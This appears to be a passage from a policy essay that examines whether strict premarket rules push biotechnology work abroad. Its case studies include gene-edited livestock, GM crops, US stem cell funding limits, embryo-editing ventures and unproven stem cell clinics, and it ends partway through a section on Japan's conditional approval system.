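In the United States, developers of modified animals have faced stricter rules than developers of modified crops. The FDA reviews an engineered animal as though the added DNA were a veterinary drug, and in 2017 it proposed treating gene-edited animals the same way. American crop rules exempt some edits that conventional breeding could have achieved, according to the Biobeef Blog of the University of California, Davis.

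Scientists reported the first engineered livestock in 1985. By late 2024, regulators worldwide had approved only two such animals for food, not counting gene-edited ones. The FDA approved one, a fast-growing salmon, in 2015 after a process that took decades. The other, a pig that lacks a sugar some people are allergic to, was approved in 2020, but only for 1,000 pigs a year at one site. Canadian researchers shelved a third animal, a pig with less polluting manure, after a long attempt to get it approved. Lubieniechi and colleagues blame regulatory cost and delay, but also note that public-sector scientists developed most of the early animals without a large company's backing.

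In 2019, Charles Long of Texas A&M University was preparing to look for partners in Brazil to take over his work on gene-edited cattle. "I'm going to move the entire damn project down there," he told *Nature*. The Genetic Literacy Project, a website that supports agricultural biotechnology, posted the quotation in an extract titled *Animal gene-editing researchers leaving US to escape FDA's 'regulatory confusion'*.

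That headline leaves out half of the explanation. The original story, *Gene-edited animal creators look beyond US market* (2019), attributes such plans to both regulatory confusion and a lack of funding. Long had struggled for 20 years to win government money, and another researcher could recall only one federal grant for modified livestock in about 30 years. The two problems are connected, since companies are less willing to pay for research on animals they may never be able to sell. But easier rules would not have filled the gap in public funding, and Long had only stated a plan, which is weaker evidence than a completed move.

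Brazil had become attractive partly because its biosafety commission ruled in October 2018 that hornless cattle, edited in cooperation with the American firm Recombinetics, were conventional animals. In 2019, FDA scientists found that one of the company's hornless bulls carried stray bacterial DNA, including genes for antibiotic resistance, which the developers had missed. Nobody showed that this DNA was dangerous, but its discovery shows that a closer review can find mistakes a developer has overlooked. The Brazilian project was on hold that year while researchers worked on a new line of cattle, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's tracker of gene-editing rules.

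In 2025, the FDA approved a gene-edited pig that resists a costly virus. The Manitoba Co-operator's *Developing nations outpace Canada on gene-editing livestock* reports that Genus PIC, a large breeding company, said it would not sell the pig until Canada, Mexico and Japan had approved it too. American farmers export pork, so an importing country's rules can delay a product even after the exporting country has approved it.

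### Whether the crops caused the harms people feared

Farmers outside Europe have grown modified crops for about three decades, which provides evidence on what Europe avoided. The evidence is strongest on food safety. A major 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale posed a greater risk to human health than conventional ones. Smyth and colleagues also cite a review of feeding data covering more than 100 billion farm animals, which found no effect on the animals' health or the nutritional profile of their products.

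This evidence applies to crops that had already passed some form of review in the countries that grew them, so it supports the lighter rules of Canada or the United States more than it supports having no rules. Most farm animals also die too young to show slow-developing diseases. Even so, the large health effects that opponents predicted have not appeared.

Many modified crops survive a particular weedkiller, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. If farmers use the same chemical year after year, the few weeds that tolerate it survive and multiply. Farmers then have to spray more or switch to other chemicals. The National Academies called the evolution of resistance in weeds and insects a major agricultural problem. Weed resistance can occur with any herbicide-tolerant crop, including one bred conventionally. A safety study of a single plant is unlikely to detect it,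 because resistance results from how thousands of farmers use the crop over many years.

Gene flow is the spread of a crop's added genes to related plants through pollen. The National Academies found that it had occurred, but found no case of it harming a wild species. The risk depends on both the crop and where it is grown. In Europe, maize has no wild relatives to cross with, whereas oilseed rape has several.

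The EU avoided adding to its own weed problem by keeping herbicide-tolerant crops out of its fields, but it continued to import them. Defez and colleagues put modified soy at about 83% of the soy Europe uses, and Italy alone consumes 5,000 tonnes of it a day. The environmental harm from growing that soy falls mainly on the Americas.

Little of this is displacement in the strict sense. American and Argentine farmers adopted modified soy because it suited them and would probably have adopted it whatever Europe's rules were. Romania is a clearer example. Its farmers grew herbicide-tolerant soy from 1999 until 2006 and had to stop when the country joined the EU. Hundleby and Harwood report that the area planted with soy fell by 70% within two years and that Romania went from exporting soy to importing vegetable protein. Joining the EU also changed farm subsidies and trade, so the ban may not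 explain the whole drop.

### Golden rice and the cost of delay

Golden rice has added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind and kill young children, and researchers at three Asian rice institutes estimate that the rice could supply 30–50% of the vitamin A people need. Universities and public institutes developed it, and Greenpeace campaigned against it for years.

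Smyth and colleagues write that delays in India between 2004 and 2014 led to the loss of 1.4 million lives. The original figure, from a study by the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, was 1.4 million life-years, which combine years lost to early death with years of healthy life lost to illness or blindness. If every lost year came from the death of a child who would otherwise have lived another 60 years, the total would correspond to about 23,000 deaths.

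The estimate also assumes that farmers could have had a good variety of the rice by 2004, when it starts counting losses. In 2014, the International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding golden rice for Asian farmers, reported that its leading version had yielded less than local varieties in field trials. Few poor farmers would choose a crop that produced less, so much of the decade in the estimate passed before breeders had a variety that farmers were likely to plant. Strict trial rules may have slowed the breeding, but the estimate does not separate that delay from ordinary technical failure.

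Families would also have had to accept yellow rice and eat it regularly, and some children would have received vitamin A from supplements or other food anyway. If regulation or protest held up a working variety by even a year or two, people probably died because of the delay, but the 1.4 million figure doesn't show how many, even with its unit corrected.

Estimates are more reliable when a finished product was already on sale elsewhere. Australia's national regulator approved herbicide-tolerant canola in 2004, but several states kept it out for years while Canadian farmers grew it. A study comparing the two countries, cited by Smyth and colleagues, found that by 2014 the delay had cost Australian farmers A$485 million in potential revenue and led them to apply an extra 6.5 million kilograms of chemicals. These figures are uncertain too, because farms in the two countries differ, but they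 don't depend on a guess about when the crop would have been ready.

European rules may have helped delay modified crops in poorer countries. An exporter can lose a whole shipment of grain if it contains traces of a modified crop that the importing country has not approved. Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States approved golden rice as food in 2017 and 2018, although nobody planned to sell it there, so that traces in other rice would not disrupt trade. Without such approvals, a farming country may reject a crop to protect its exports. Strict rules in the importing country then lead to stricter decisions abroad, the opposite of what critics of strict rules usually predict.

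### The new European law

In June 2026, the EU adopted a law that will remove many gene-edited plants from its rules on genetically modified organisms. The European Commission says the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old rules.

The European Parliament and Council's law, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), covers plants with targeted mutations or with added genes from species that breeders could have crossed with them. Category 1 plants have only changes that could have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding, within limits on the size and number of changes. An authority must verify this before release, but the developer does not have to prove the plant safe. All other plants under the law are in category 2 and still need authorisation.

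Lawmakers kept herbicide-tolerant plants out of category 1, whatever the size of the genetic change, partly because of resistant weeds. They also excluded plants that produce known insecticides, which can harm pollinators. Crops with genes from unrelated species, such as MON810, and all modified animals stay under the old rules. The new rules apply to both imported and European plants, according to the European Parliament.

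Ricroch and colleagues found that all the recent European trials of edited plants would have qualified for category 1 under the Commission's draft. That may be because developers were already avoiding plants that would be hard to sell. Trials have resumed in Italy before the new law applies. Italy's parliament voted in 2023 to allow field experiments with edited plants, and in 2024 Italian researchers gave notice of four trials, as many as in Spain.

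## Embryo research and gene-editing scientists

Most limits on embryo research have been moral bans or funding restrictions, not premarket proof rules. A seed company could send European regulators its safety data, but a scientist who wanted to take cells from a human embryo could not win over opponents that way, because they objected to destroying the embryo. These limits are therefore evidence of how readily scientists move when a country restricts their work, but not of whether proof rules fail.

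If restrictions drive work abroad, the effect should be easy to find among biologists, because they need only a laboratory and a salary, which many countries can offer, and their published papers show where they worked.

### The American funding limit of 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any cell type in the body, and researchers hoped to use them to treat diseases such as Parkinson's and type 1 diabetes. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Extracting the cells normally destroys the embryo, and Congress had barred federal money for such research since 1996, so the company Geron paid for his work. The isolated cells keep dividing in the laboratory, forming a "line" that other scientists can share.

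In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, where, he said, "the life or death decision has already been made". It would not pay for making new lines or for studying lines made later. Private, state and local funders could still support any of this work.

Levine (2006) reports in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* that Bush expected more than sixty stem cell lines to qualify for federal funding, but only 21 were on the approved list five years later. Scientists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments. Researchers who wanted newer lines had to find private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist in *Bush and Science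 at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work in the field.

The policy was much milder than a ban and produced the first federal grants for this research. The Clinton administration had invited applications in 2000 but made no awards. By 2005, the government was spending about $24 million a year on human embryonic stem cells. President Obama opened federal funding to newer stem cell lines in 2009.

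### How far American research fell behind

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, searched for every paper published between November 1998 and the end of 2004 that had used or derived human embryonic stem cells, and found 132. From 2002 onwards, scientists outside the United States published significantly more of these papers than Americans did. A comparison of journals for 2002–2004 included 53 foreign papers, 32 American ones and 23 from international collaborations.

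American scientists were still working in the field. Their papers appeared in more influential journals on average, and 32 of the 74 institutions that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004 were American.

Only 19 of the 132 papers involved lines that were ineligible for federal money, and two-thirds used lines from Wisconsin. So a lack of eligible cells can't have directly prevented Americans from doing most of the work that foreign scientists were publishing. Uncertainty and the trouble of running two laboratories may have deterred more people. However, the count excludes American projects that would have used newer lines but never began.

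A gap in publications could also have opened without any funding limit, as other countries invested more in science. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) tried to remove such general trends. They took 16 papers that had established the field by 2001 and counted the later papers citing them, year by year, inside and outside the United States. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference was also an American breakthrough from 1998 in the same broad area of biology, but nobody had restricted its funding.

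The estimate compares how far American output lagged foreign output in stem cells with how far it lagged in RNA interference. If foreign output on stem cells tripled while American output doubled, and both grew equally in RNA interference, the American shortfall would be one-third. If American output lagged by the same amount in both fields, the estimated effect of the policy would be zero.

| Period | American shortfall in stem cell research |
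|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

By 2007, the shortfall was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Over the whole period, Furman and colleagues put it at 35–40%.

The drop in 2001 came too early for Bush's August announcement to explain it. The paper puts the lag between research and publication at roughly six months to a year, so most papers from 2001 reflect decisions made before August. It attributes the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze grant applications. That is plausible, but it means the estimate combines the effect of the limit with the effect of uncertainty about what the limit would be.

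The result also depends on the comparison group. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells instead of RNA interference, they found a clear shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison because laboratories could switch between types of stem cell. But if Americans had switched to the unrestricted adult and animal cells, the shortfall should have looked larger. Either the limit also hurt research on those cells, or the main estimate is somewhat too high.

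Britain, Israel and several Asian countries may also have widened the gap by increasing their support for embryonic stem cell research, which would raise foreign output even if American scientists did no less. According to *The race is on*, a later analysis of publications, American output slowed between 2008 and 2010 and fell in the final year, while foreign output kept growing. The US government had loosened its funding rules by then, but the change may have come too late to affect many of those papers.

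### Moving, collaborating and finding other money

People at the time expected scientists to emigrate. Brickley reports in *Scientists Seek Passports to Freer Environments* that Harry Griffin of Scotland's Roslin Institute predicted a "reverse brain drain" from the United States before Bush announced his policy. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist in San Francisco, left for Britain that year. He had decided to go before the policy existed and blamed political uncertainty.

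To find out whether others might follow, Levine surveyed 1,033 stem cell scientists in the United States in late 2005 and received 365 usable replies. A few months later, 1,029 biomedical researchers in less controversial fields answered a similar survey. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% in the other fields.

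The gap in job offers from abroad was larger. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes Levine's finding that heads of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as their peers to have had a foreign offer in the past year. About 12% had received both a foreign and a domestic offer. But a fashionable field attracts offers whatever its rules, and not everyone who gets an offer moves. Only about a third of the people contacted replied, and those thinking of leaving may have been more likely to do so.

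Addresses on published papers give little sign that American embryonic stem cell researchers left the country in large numbers. Among those who changed cities, the share going abroad jumped in 2003 but soon fell back.

Many stem cell scientists who wanted more favorable policies could find them in another state. In November 2004, California's voters approved about $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. California accounted for 34% of the job offers reported by stem cell scientists and 11% of those reported by scientists in other fields. Levine also found that heads of stem cell laboratories in restrictive states were more inclined to leave than their colleagues in other fields in the same states, which suggests that the reason was state policy rather than salaries or climate.

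Other scientists stayed home and collaborated with foreigners. Furman and colleagues found that papers with only American authors fell the most. Papers coauthored by Americans and foreigners fell in 2001 but showed no shortfall after that. A partner in Britain or Israel could work with new lines under local rules while the American laboratory did other parts of the project.

Private donors replaced some of the missing federal money. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. Nationally, private funding for the field seems to have roughly matched public funding. State money arrived too late to start the recovery, because lawsuits held up California's programme and New Jersey made the first state research grants only in December 2005.

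Universities without rich donors had a harder time. The average shortfall was about 33% at the top 25 American research universities, which recovered almost completely, and 46% at other institutions. Large drug companies had a similar advantage over small ones after 1962. For stem cell researchers, though, the advantage was mostly money to continue working at home, and emigration was probably the least common response.

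### Gene scientists after CRISPR

The stem cell studies cover one country and one policy. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt looked for a general pattern by comparing 39 countries before and after the gene-editing tool CRISPR appeared in 2012.

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt first gave each country's rules a single score by combining ratings from three published surveys of national policies on gene editing, on changes that children would inherit, and on research with modified embryos. The scores average zero and run from −2.1 for the most permissive country to 3.3 for the strictest.

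The study tracked where more than 100,000 researchers worked, using the affiliations listed on about 120,000 genetic engineering papers from 2002 to 2021. If someone listed a Japanese university on one paper and a British one on the next, the study counted a move from Japan to Britain. In 2005, for example, it counted 12 moves in that direction and 10 the other way. It excluded researchers who had published nothing before CRISPR, so that newcomers to the field would not distort the comparison.

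They then tested whether the difference in strictness between two countries predicted how many scientists moved from one to the other each year. Before 2012, there was no clear relationship. Afterwards, each additional point of strictness in the destination, relative to the country of origin, was associated with about 0.03 fewer moves a year between the two countries. The result was statistically significant at the 5% level with adjustments for national income, research spending and universities, and at the weaker 10% level without them.

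This small number adds up over many countries and years. A country at the top of the scale is 3.3 points stricter than average, so with 38 possible countries of origin over eight years, it would lose 0.03 × 3.3 × 38 × 8, or about 30 scientists. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt estimate that Germany, which has strict rules, lost about 31 between 2012 and 2019.

The loss is about four scientists a year. Of the 262,377 employment records in the data, roughly 71,000 (27%) show a move across a border. Strict rules may have influenced some careers, but they explain very little of where gene scientists went. The loss could still matter if the people who left were unusually good, which a count does not measure.

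Their check on scientists in an unrelated field, the study of mental health and eating disorders, showed no significant shift, but the margins of error are wide. With adjustments for income and research spending, the 95% interval runs from about −0.035 to 0.023, which just includes −0.034, the effect they found for gene scientists. The check therefore cannot quite rule out a shift of the same size among mental health researchers.

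The measurements are also rough. Each country has one score for the whole period, although some changed their rules. The scores mostly concern human embryos and inherited genetic changes, while the "genetic engineering" category also includes scientists who modify bacteria or maize. Including so many unaffected scientists could hide a larger effect among embryo researchers. Errors in matching names could make the estimated effect too large or too small, since two people with the same name in different countries can look like one person who moved. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt reduced that problem by dropping very common names.

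They also looked for displacement in commercial work. After 2012, each additional point of strictness was associated with about one fewer gene therapy trial a year in a country and about 180 fewer patent applications. The result for trials was significant only at the 10% level. Scientists in strict countries did not significantly increase their collaboration with foreign authors. The trial and patent figures also don't separate work that moved from work that companies dropped or never started, and permissive countries such as China were expanding their research for many other reasons.

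Gene-editing research in permissive countries may have been less reliable. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt mention that countries with weaker rules had more retracted gene-editing studies. This is only a correlation, and journals retract papers for honest mistakes as well as fraud, so it is weak evidence of danger to patients.

### How a scandal abroad affects support at home

Even if few scientists move, an experiment in a permissive country can affect research elsewhere by damaging public trust. In July 2020, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt tested this in an online survey of 1,075 Americans. Everyone read a short explanation of gene editing. All but a control group then read an invented news story about scientists who had deleted genes linked to cancer from a group of babies. Each reader got a version set in the United States, Britain or China, chosen at random and otherwise identical.

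Participants then rated their agreement with four statements from 0 to 10. The table shows how the story changed the average rating for three of the statements, compared with people who had read no story.

| Location of the invented scandal | Public funding for gene-editing research | Patients' access to gene-editing treatments | Belief that American scientists work safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.55 | −0.52 | −0.38 |
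| Britain | −0.64 | −0.37 | −0.06 |
| China | −0.91 | −0.82 | −0.45 |

A foreign scandal reduced support for American research funding at least as much as a domestic one. The differences between countries were not statistically significant, so the larger numbers for China may be due to chance. The British story had no detectable effect on trust in American scientists. None of the stories increased support for stricter regulation, perhaps because most people already wanted strict rules.

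The experiment shows that opinions can shift within minutes of reading a story, but it doesn't show that they stay changed or that politicians respond. The number of participants is also slightly unclear, since the main results table includes about 1,200 responses instead of 1,075. More importantly, participants were never told that weak rules had caused the scandal. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a country faces consequences for misconduct abroad, but it doesn't show that permissive rules lead to more misconduct.

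Scandals have had lasting effects on research, including some scandals in strict countries. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR, recalled that his death made gene therapy research mostly disappear for at least a decade. In 2005, South Korea's most celebrated cloning researcher turned out to have fabricated results and pressured women in his laboratory to donate eggs. His misconduct led to stricter rules, which some other Korean cloning researchers later went abroad to escape.

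### A birth in Mexico

In 2016, a couple from Jordan had a son with the help of John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York. The mother carried a defect in the small amount of DNA held in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy. Children inherit this DNA from their mother, and the defect had caused a fatal disease in her two previous children. Zhang's team used a technique called mitochondrial replacement. They moved the nuclear DNA from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, then fertilised the donor's egg.

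The team made the embryo in New York but placed it in the mother's womb in Mexico. Since late 2015, Congress had barred the FDA from considering any application for research that would create an embryo with an inheritable genetic change. Zhang therefore could not have obtained permission in the United States, however strong his evidence. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, whom O'Brien-Udry and Pratt cite, writes that American scientists took embryo work to Mexico "so as to not violate US federal law".

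The rule was easy to avoid because a doctor could keep the laboratory in the United States and go abroad with the patient only for the embryo transfer. American officials still had some power over Zhang because his business was in New York. In 2017, the FDA wrote to him, objecting that his company had exported the embryo and was still advertising the technique. The letter came more than a year after the birth, too late to protect this child from any risk.

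The parents had lost two children and wanted a healthy child who was genetically related to both of them. People in that position will accept much travel, cost and medical uncertainty. Zhang had a humanitarian reason to help them and a commercial interest in a new fertility treatment.

Britain's approach was closer to a premarket proof rule. Parliament legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015 after several expert reviews of its safety, but clinics needed a licence and separate approval for each patient. The regulator did not allow clinics to apply until December 2016, after the boy's birth. In 2025, a team in Newcastle reported eight babies born through the British programme. Families waited a long time, but doctors could follow a group of children under an agreed plan and learn much more than they could from the single birth in Mexico.

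### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court later revealed a third child. He had used CRISPR to try to make the children resistant to HIV, which their fathers had. Clinics can already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm before fertilisation, so the children faced the risks of editing for little medical benefit.

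He Jiankui was a Chinese scientist at a Chinese university, and no foreign ban had pushed his experiment there. The case is therefore not an example of displacement, though it is often cited as a warning about permissive countries. China's rules were also stricter on paper than its reputation suggests. Guidelines from 2003 forbade doctors to start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo, but they carried no clear criminal penalty. He Jiankui avoided scrutiny with forged ethics papers, and forgery would have been a risk under stricter rules as well.

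Chinese authorities acted only after He Jiankui announced his work. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt note that China at first celebrated the achievement. It prosecuted him after an international outcry, and Scientific American reports that he spent three years in prison and was fined three million yuan, about $430,000. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The reaction abroad thus led a permissive country to tighten its rules, although the usual fear is that countries will compete by loosening them.

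He Jiankui seems to have wanted scientific fame, and he announced the births himself. A scientist who wants fame is relatively easy to catch afterwards, because becoming famous requires telling people about the work. A private clinic with paying customers would have less reason to publicise its work.

The researcher Krishanu Saha told Scientific American that some people now cite the children as evidence that embryo editing is safe, because nobody has reported any problems. Three children are far too few to show that. Even if a procedure seriously harmed 60% of the children born from it, all three would have about a 6% chance of escaping harm. Some effects of editing might also take decades to appear.

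### Companies looking for a country

In 2025, three American start-ups were working towards gene-edited babies. Bootstrap Bio, in California, was raising money for technology to prevent inherited disease or enhance desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). Manhattan Genomics, in New York, said it wanted to correct harmful mutations. The technology executives Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong backed the third, Preventive.

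American law gives such companies a strong reason to look abroad. USC's *Build-A-Baby* notes that the FDA cannot review trials of embryo editing. Katherine Long, a reporter who investigated Preventive, told KQED that the company was exploring other places to do the research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. According to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*, Preventive denied that it was working towards a baby and said it was doing only pre-clinical research.

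So far, these are only reports of plans, and two of the three companies, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, have closed. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. A permissive country can remove a legal obstacle, but companies still need investors and technology that works.

An embryo-editing company might need to move only the pregnancy abroad, as Zhang did. Scientists in the United States can edit embryos in the laboratory with private money as long as they don't use them to start a pregnancy, and the Columbia University biologist Dieter Egli has done so. Customers could then travel to a foreign clinic, as patients already do for unproven stem cell treatments. One entrepreneur told the writer Walter Isaacson that people who could afford edited babies would be willing to travel, a remark that O'Brien-Udry and Pratt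 cite.

The harm from such a treatment would be harder to reverse than the harm from a bad drug, because the children could pass the changes on to their own children. The home country would also have to deal with the results if the families returned. It could punish a doctor or company within its reach, just as the FDA could at least warn Zhang, but it would have less power over a company with its staff, clinic and money abroad.

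Undark (2026) reports that Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, has since started another company, Origin Genomics. The company is testing its methods on cells in New York. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, writes that it aims to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. Under a premarket proof rule, evidence of this could earn the company permission for a trial in the United States. Current law bars the FDA from considering such evidence, so a company with good results would have the same reason to go abroad as a company with none.

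## Stem cell treatments sold without proof

Clinics in many countries sell stem cell injections for arthritis, stroke, multiple sclerosis and other conditions without having shown that the injections work. The United States requires proof before most of these treatments can be sold. A clinic with good trial results could win permission to sell, unlike an embryo-editing company, but few clinics have tried. Some sellers have moved treatment abroad, while thousands of clinics operate in the United States.

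### What clinics sell

The cells usually come from adults or birth tissue, not embryos. A doctor may remove some of the patient's fat, process it to isolate a mixture of cells, and inject the mixture into a knee or a vein. Other clinics buy products made from donated umbilical cords. Sellers say the cells will repair damaged tissue. The idea has some basis, since bone marrow transplants, which use blood-forming stem cells, have long worked against leukaemia.

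The evidence for most of the newer treatments is poor. Knoepfler (2025), a stem cell biologist and long-standing critic of the clinics, writes in *FDA secures major win as SCOTUS lets stem cell clinic ruling stand* that stem cells may make up ten per cent or less of the mixture taken from fat, and that the injected cells probably survive only days or weeks. He knows of no conclusive controlled trial showing that the mixture helps with any specific condition.

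Customers have to judge the claims largely on their own. In *Weighing up the evidence used by direct-to-consumer stem cell businesses*, Cook, Richey and colleagues (2021) studied the websites of 59 businesses in the southwestern United States. The sites relied less on randomised trials than on evidence that has some scientific basis but is hard for patients to interpret. Clinics also recruit patients through what they call educational seminars, which *The Stem Cell Hard Sell* compares to infomercials.

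### Why the cells count as drugs

American law defines a drug as anything intended to treat a disease or to affect the structure or function of the body. The Congressional Research Service's *Ninth Circuit Rules on FDA Regulation of HCT/Ps* (2025) explains how the FDA applies this definition to human cells. By default, a company must prove in trials that the cells are safe and effective. Lighter rules, meant mainly to prevent infection, apply if the company has barely altered the cells and they will do the same basic job in the patient as before. A surgeon who removes tissue and puts it back into the same patient during the same operation is exempt from both sets of rules.

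These distinctions roughly match the risks. Skin moved from a thigh to a burned arm still works as skin, but fat cells have no natural role in repairing an eye, so how they behave in fat is little guide to what they will do there. Growing or processing cells can also change them. In *Wyoming Lawmakers Move To Bypass FDA On Stem Cell Treatments* (Sonntag, 2026), Krishanu Saha, the researcher who commented on the edited Chinese children, calls cancer the main danger because stem cells multiply so readily.

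### Treatment across the border

Celltex, a company in Houston, Texas, took fat from its customers, grew stem cells from it in a laboratory and supplied the cells to doctors for injection. In 2012, the FDA warned Celltex that the cells were an unapproved drug. The company stopped treating patients in the United States, and *Nature* reported in January 2013 that it would send them to Mexico instead. Its customers were still largely American, and only the injections had to move abroad, much as John Zhang moved only the embryo transfer.

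This is the kind of displacement that critics of strict rules describe, and it is more worrying than a drug company running a trial in Australia. The drug company wants data that the FDA will accept, whereas a clinic that charges for an unproven treatment gains little from finding out whether it works. The clinic's patients also go home, often to doctors who do not know exactly what the clinic gave their patients.

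Aaron Berkowitz and colleagues described one of the worst outcomes in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016. An American man recovering from a stroke had gone to clinics in China, Argentina and Mexico, where doctors injected stem cells into the fluid around his spinal cord. He later lost the use of his legs. His doctors found a growing mass in his spine, and genetic tests showed that its cells had come from someone else. It is hard to know which clinic was responsible because he had injections in all three countries.

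Weak enforcement helps such clinics grow, as do lax rules. In *Unproven stem cell-based interventions marketed as treatments in Panama*, Solis, Quintana and colleagues (2026) identify new businesses advertising there and partly blame a lack of enforcement.

### Clinics inside the strict country

In 2017, Ajay Kuriyan and colleagues reported in the same journal that three women had lost most or all of their sight after treatment at a Florida clinic. All three had macular degeneration, a common disease of the retina. Each paid $5,000, and the clinic injected cells from her own fat into both her eyes on the same day. A year later, their vision ranged from legal blindness to no perception of light.

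Patients did not need to leave the United States to receive an unproven treatment. In 2016, Leigh Turner and Paul Knoepfler published the first systematic count of American clinics selling such treatments and found 570. Turner repeated the count in 2021 and found 2,754, almost five times as many, though some of that increase may come from a more thorough search. Sonntag reports that Turner still put the number in the thousands in 2026.

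A 2022 search for sellers of one type of product, made from substances that stem cells release, found far more in the United States than in other countries. *Uncovering the gray zone* found 114 businesses worldwide, including 34 in the United States, 10 in Mexico and 8 in the United Arab Emirates. That is roughly one business for every 10 million people in the United States, 13 million in Mexico and 1.2 million in the Emirates. The search used Google and may have missed clinics that advertise in other ways, but it gives no sign that the American rule had pushed most of this trade abroad.

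Clinics could stay partly because they had found a plausible exemption. Celltex grew cells in a laboratory, which made its product hard to present as ordinary surgery. But a clinic that removed fat and injected the extracted cells on the same day could argue that it was returning a patient's own tissue during one operation. The FDA disagreed, but it gave companies more than three years, until May 2021, to start complying with the approval rules, according to Citeline's *Cell Therapy Enforcement Discretion Ending, But US FDA Still Faces Challenge*. Citeline's *FDA Ups Pressure On Stem Cell Therapy Makers To Follow Product Approval* reports that few companies used this period to seek approval. The number of clinics grew quickly during those years.

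The FDA took some clinics to court. In 2019, a federal judge found that US Stem Cell Clinic, the Florida business linked to the blinded patients, had adulterated and misbranded a drug, as Science 2.0's *US Stem Cell Clinic LLC Guilty Of Selling Adulterated Stem Cell Drug* (2019) reports, and an appeals court agreed. But another judge ruled for the clinics in a parallel case that the FDA had brought in 2018 against the California Stem Cell Treatment Center.

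The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the California ruling in September 2024. Both sides accepted that the surgical exemption applies only if the doctor puts back the same thing he or she took out. The clinics said they had removed stem cells, which were inside fat, and returned stem cells, while the FDA said they had removed fat and returned something else. The court found both readings plausible but held that only the FDA's fit the rules' purpose of matching scrutiny to risk, because the clinics' reading could let heavily processed cells escape all review. In October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the clinics' appeal, which left the ruling in place, according to AABB's *SCOTUS Declines Stem Cell Case, Upholding FDA Oversight of Cell Therapies* (2025).

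That was more than seven years after the FDA sued, and the trial judge still had to decide what the clinics must stop doing. The law professor Hank Greely told Knoepfler that the government could also stop enforcing its position or change the rules. Knoepfler expects some clinics to switch from fat cells to bone marrow or to platelets concentrated from a patient's blood, which the FDA regulates less clearly. Enforcement against one treatment may therefore lead the same clinics to sell another unproven one.

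The Florida and California cases weaken the claim that strict rules merely export danger. Much of the danger stayed in the United States because the strict rule was not strictly enforced. A stricter rule would have changed little without inspectors and quick court orders.

### How many people were harmed

Nobody knows how many patients unproven stem cell treatments have injured, or how often injuries occur, because nobody counts all the patients treated or follows them up. *Regulated, reliable, and reputable* cites case reports of injuries and deaths, often in patients treated by clinicians working outside their medical training. Such reports can show that a treatment is able to cause a particular harm, and the spinal mass and the damaged eyes were both unusual enough to leave little doubt about the cause.

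The published cases don't establish how often these treatments cause serious injury, because doctors write up only a few of the complications they see. If each of the 2,754 American clinics treated 100 patients a year, a number chosen only for illustration, there would be about 275 serious injuries a year at a rate of one in 1,000 patients and about 28 at a rate of one in 10,000. The published cases would fit either rate.

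It is also hard to tell whether a treatment caused harm, because many customers are already seriously ill and a decline or death afterward may look like the disease. *Relaxing of regulations for regenerative medicines has cascading effect internationally* (Allen, 2019) quotes Margaret Sleeboom-Faulkner, an anthropologist who studies these rules, as saying that one would expect risks to rise as standards slip, "but it's hard to prove that". No one can say whether treatment in Mexico or Panama is more dangerous than the same treatment in Florida, because none of these places has injury rates to compare.

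The financial loss is easier to see. If a treatment does nothing, every customer loses the price, including those who suffer no injury.

### Japan's conditional approval

Japan tried to get promising cell treatments to patients sooner without leaving the market to clinics. Two laws took effect in November 2014. The first covers treatments that doctors provide using unapproved cells, as well as some research. Clinics submit their plans to committees accredited by the health ministry. These committees do not require the trials a company would need to sell a product. The second law covers products that companies want to sell nationally, including gene therapies, and created the conditional approval discussed here.

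春夏冬 (2026), in *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初*, a Japanese news report, sets out how it works:

1. The company shows that the product is safe enough and that it probably works. A small trial can be sufficient.
2. The ministry approves it for up to seven years, with conditions on its use.
3. Hospitals use the product while the company collects data on patients. Public health insurance can pay for it.
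4. Before the deadline, the company applies again, and the regulator reviews safety and effectiveness afresh.
5. The product receives full approval or loses its permission.

The idea resembles the result for heart stents, where good enough monitoring after sale could have replaced the extra trials before sale. The idea depends on the monitoring producing a clear answer.

| Product and year of conditional approval | Evidence at the time | Result |
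|---|---|---|
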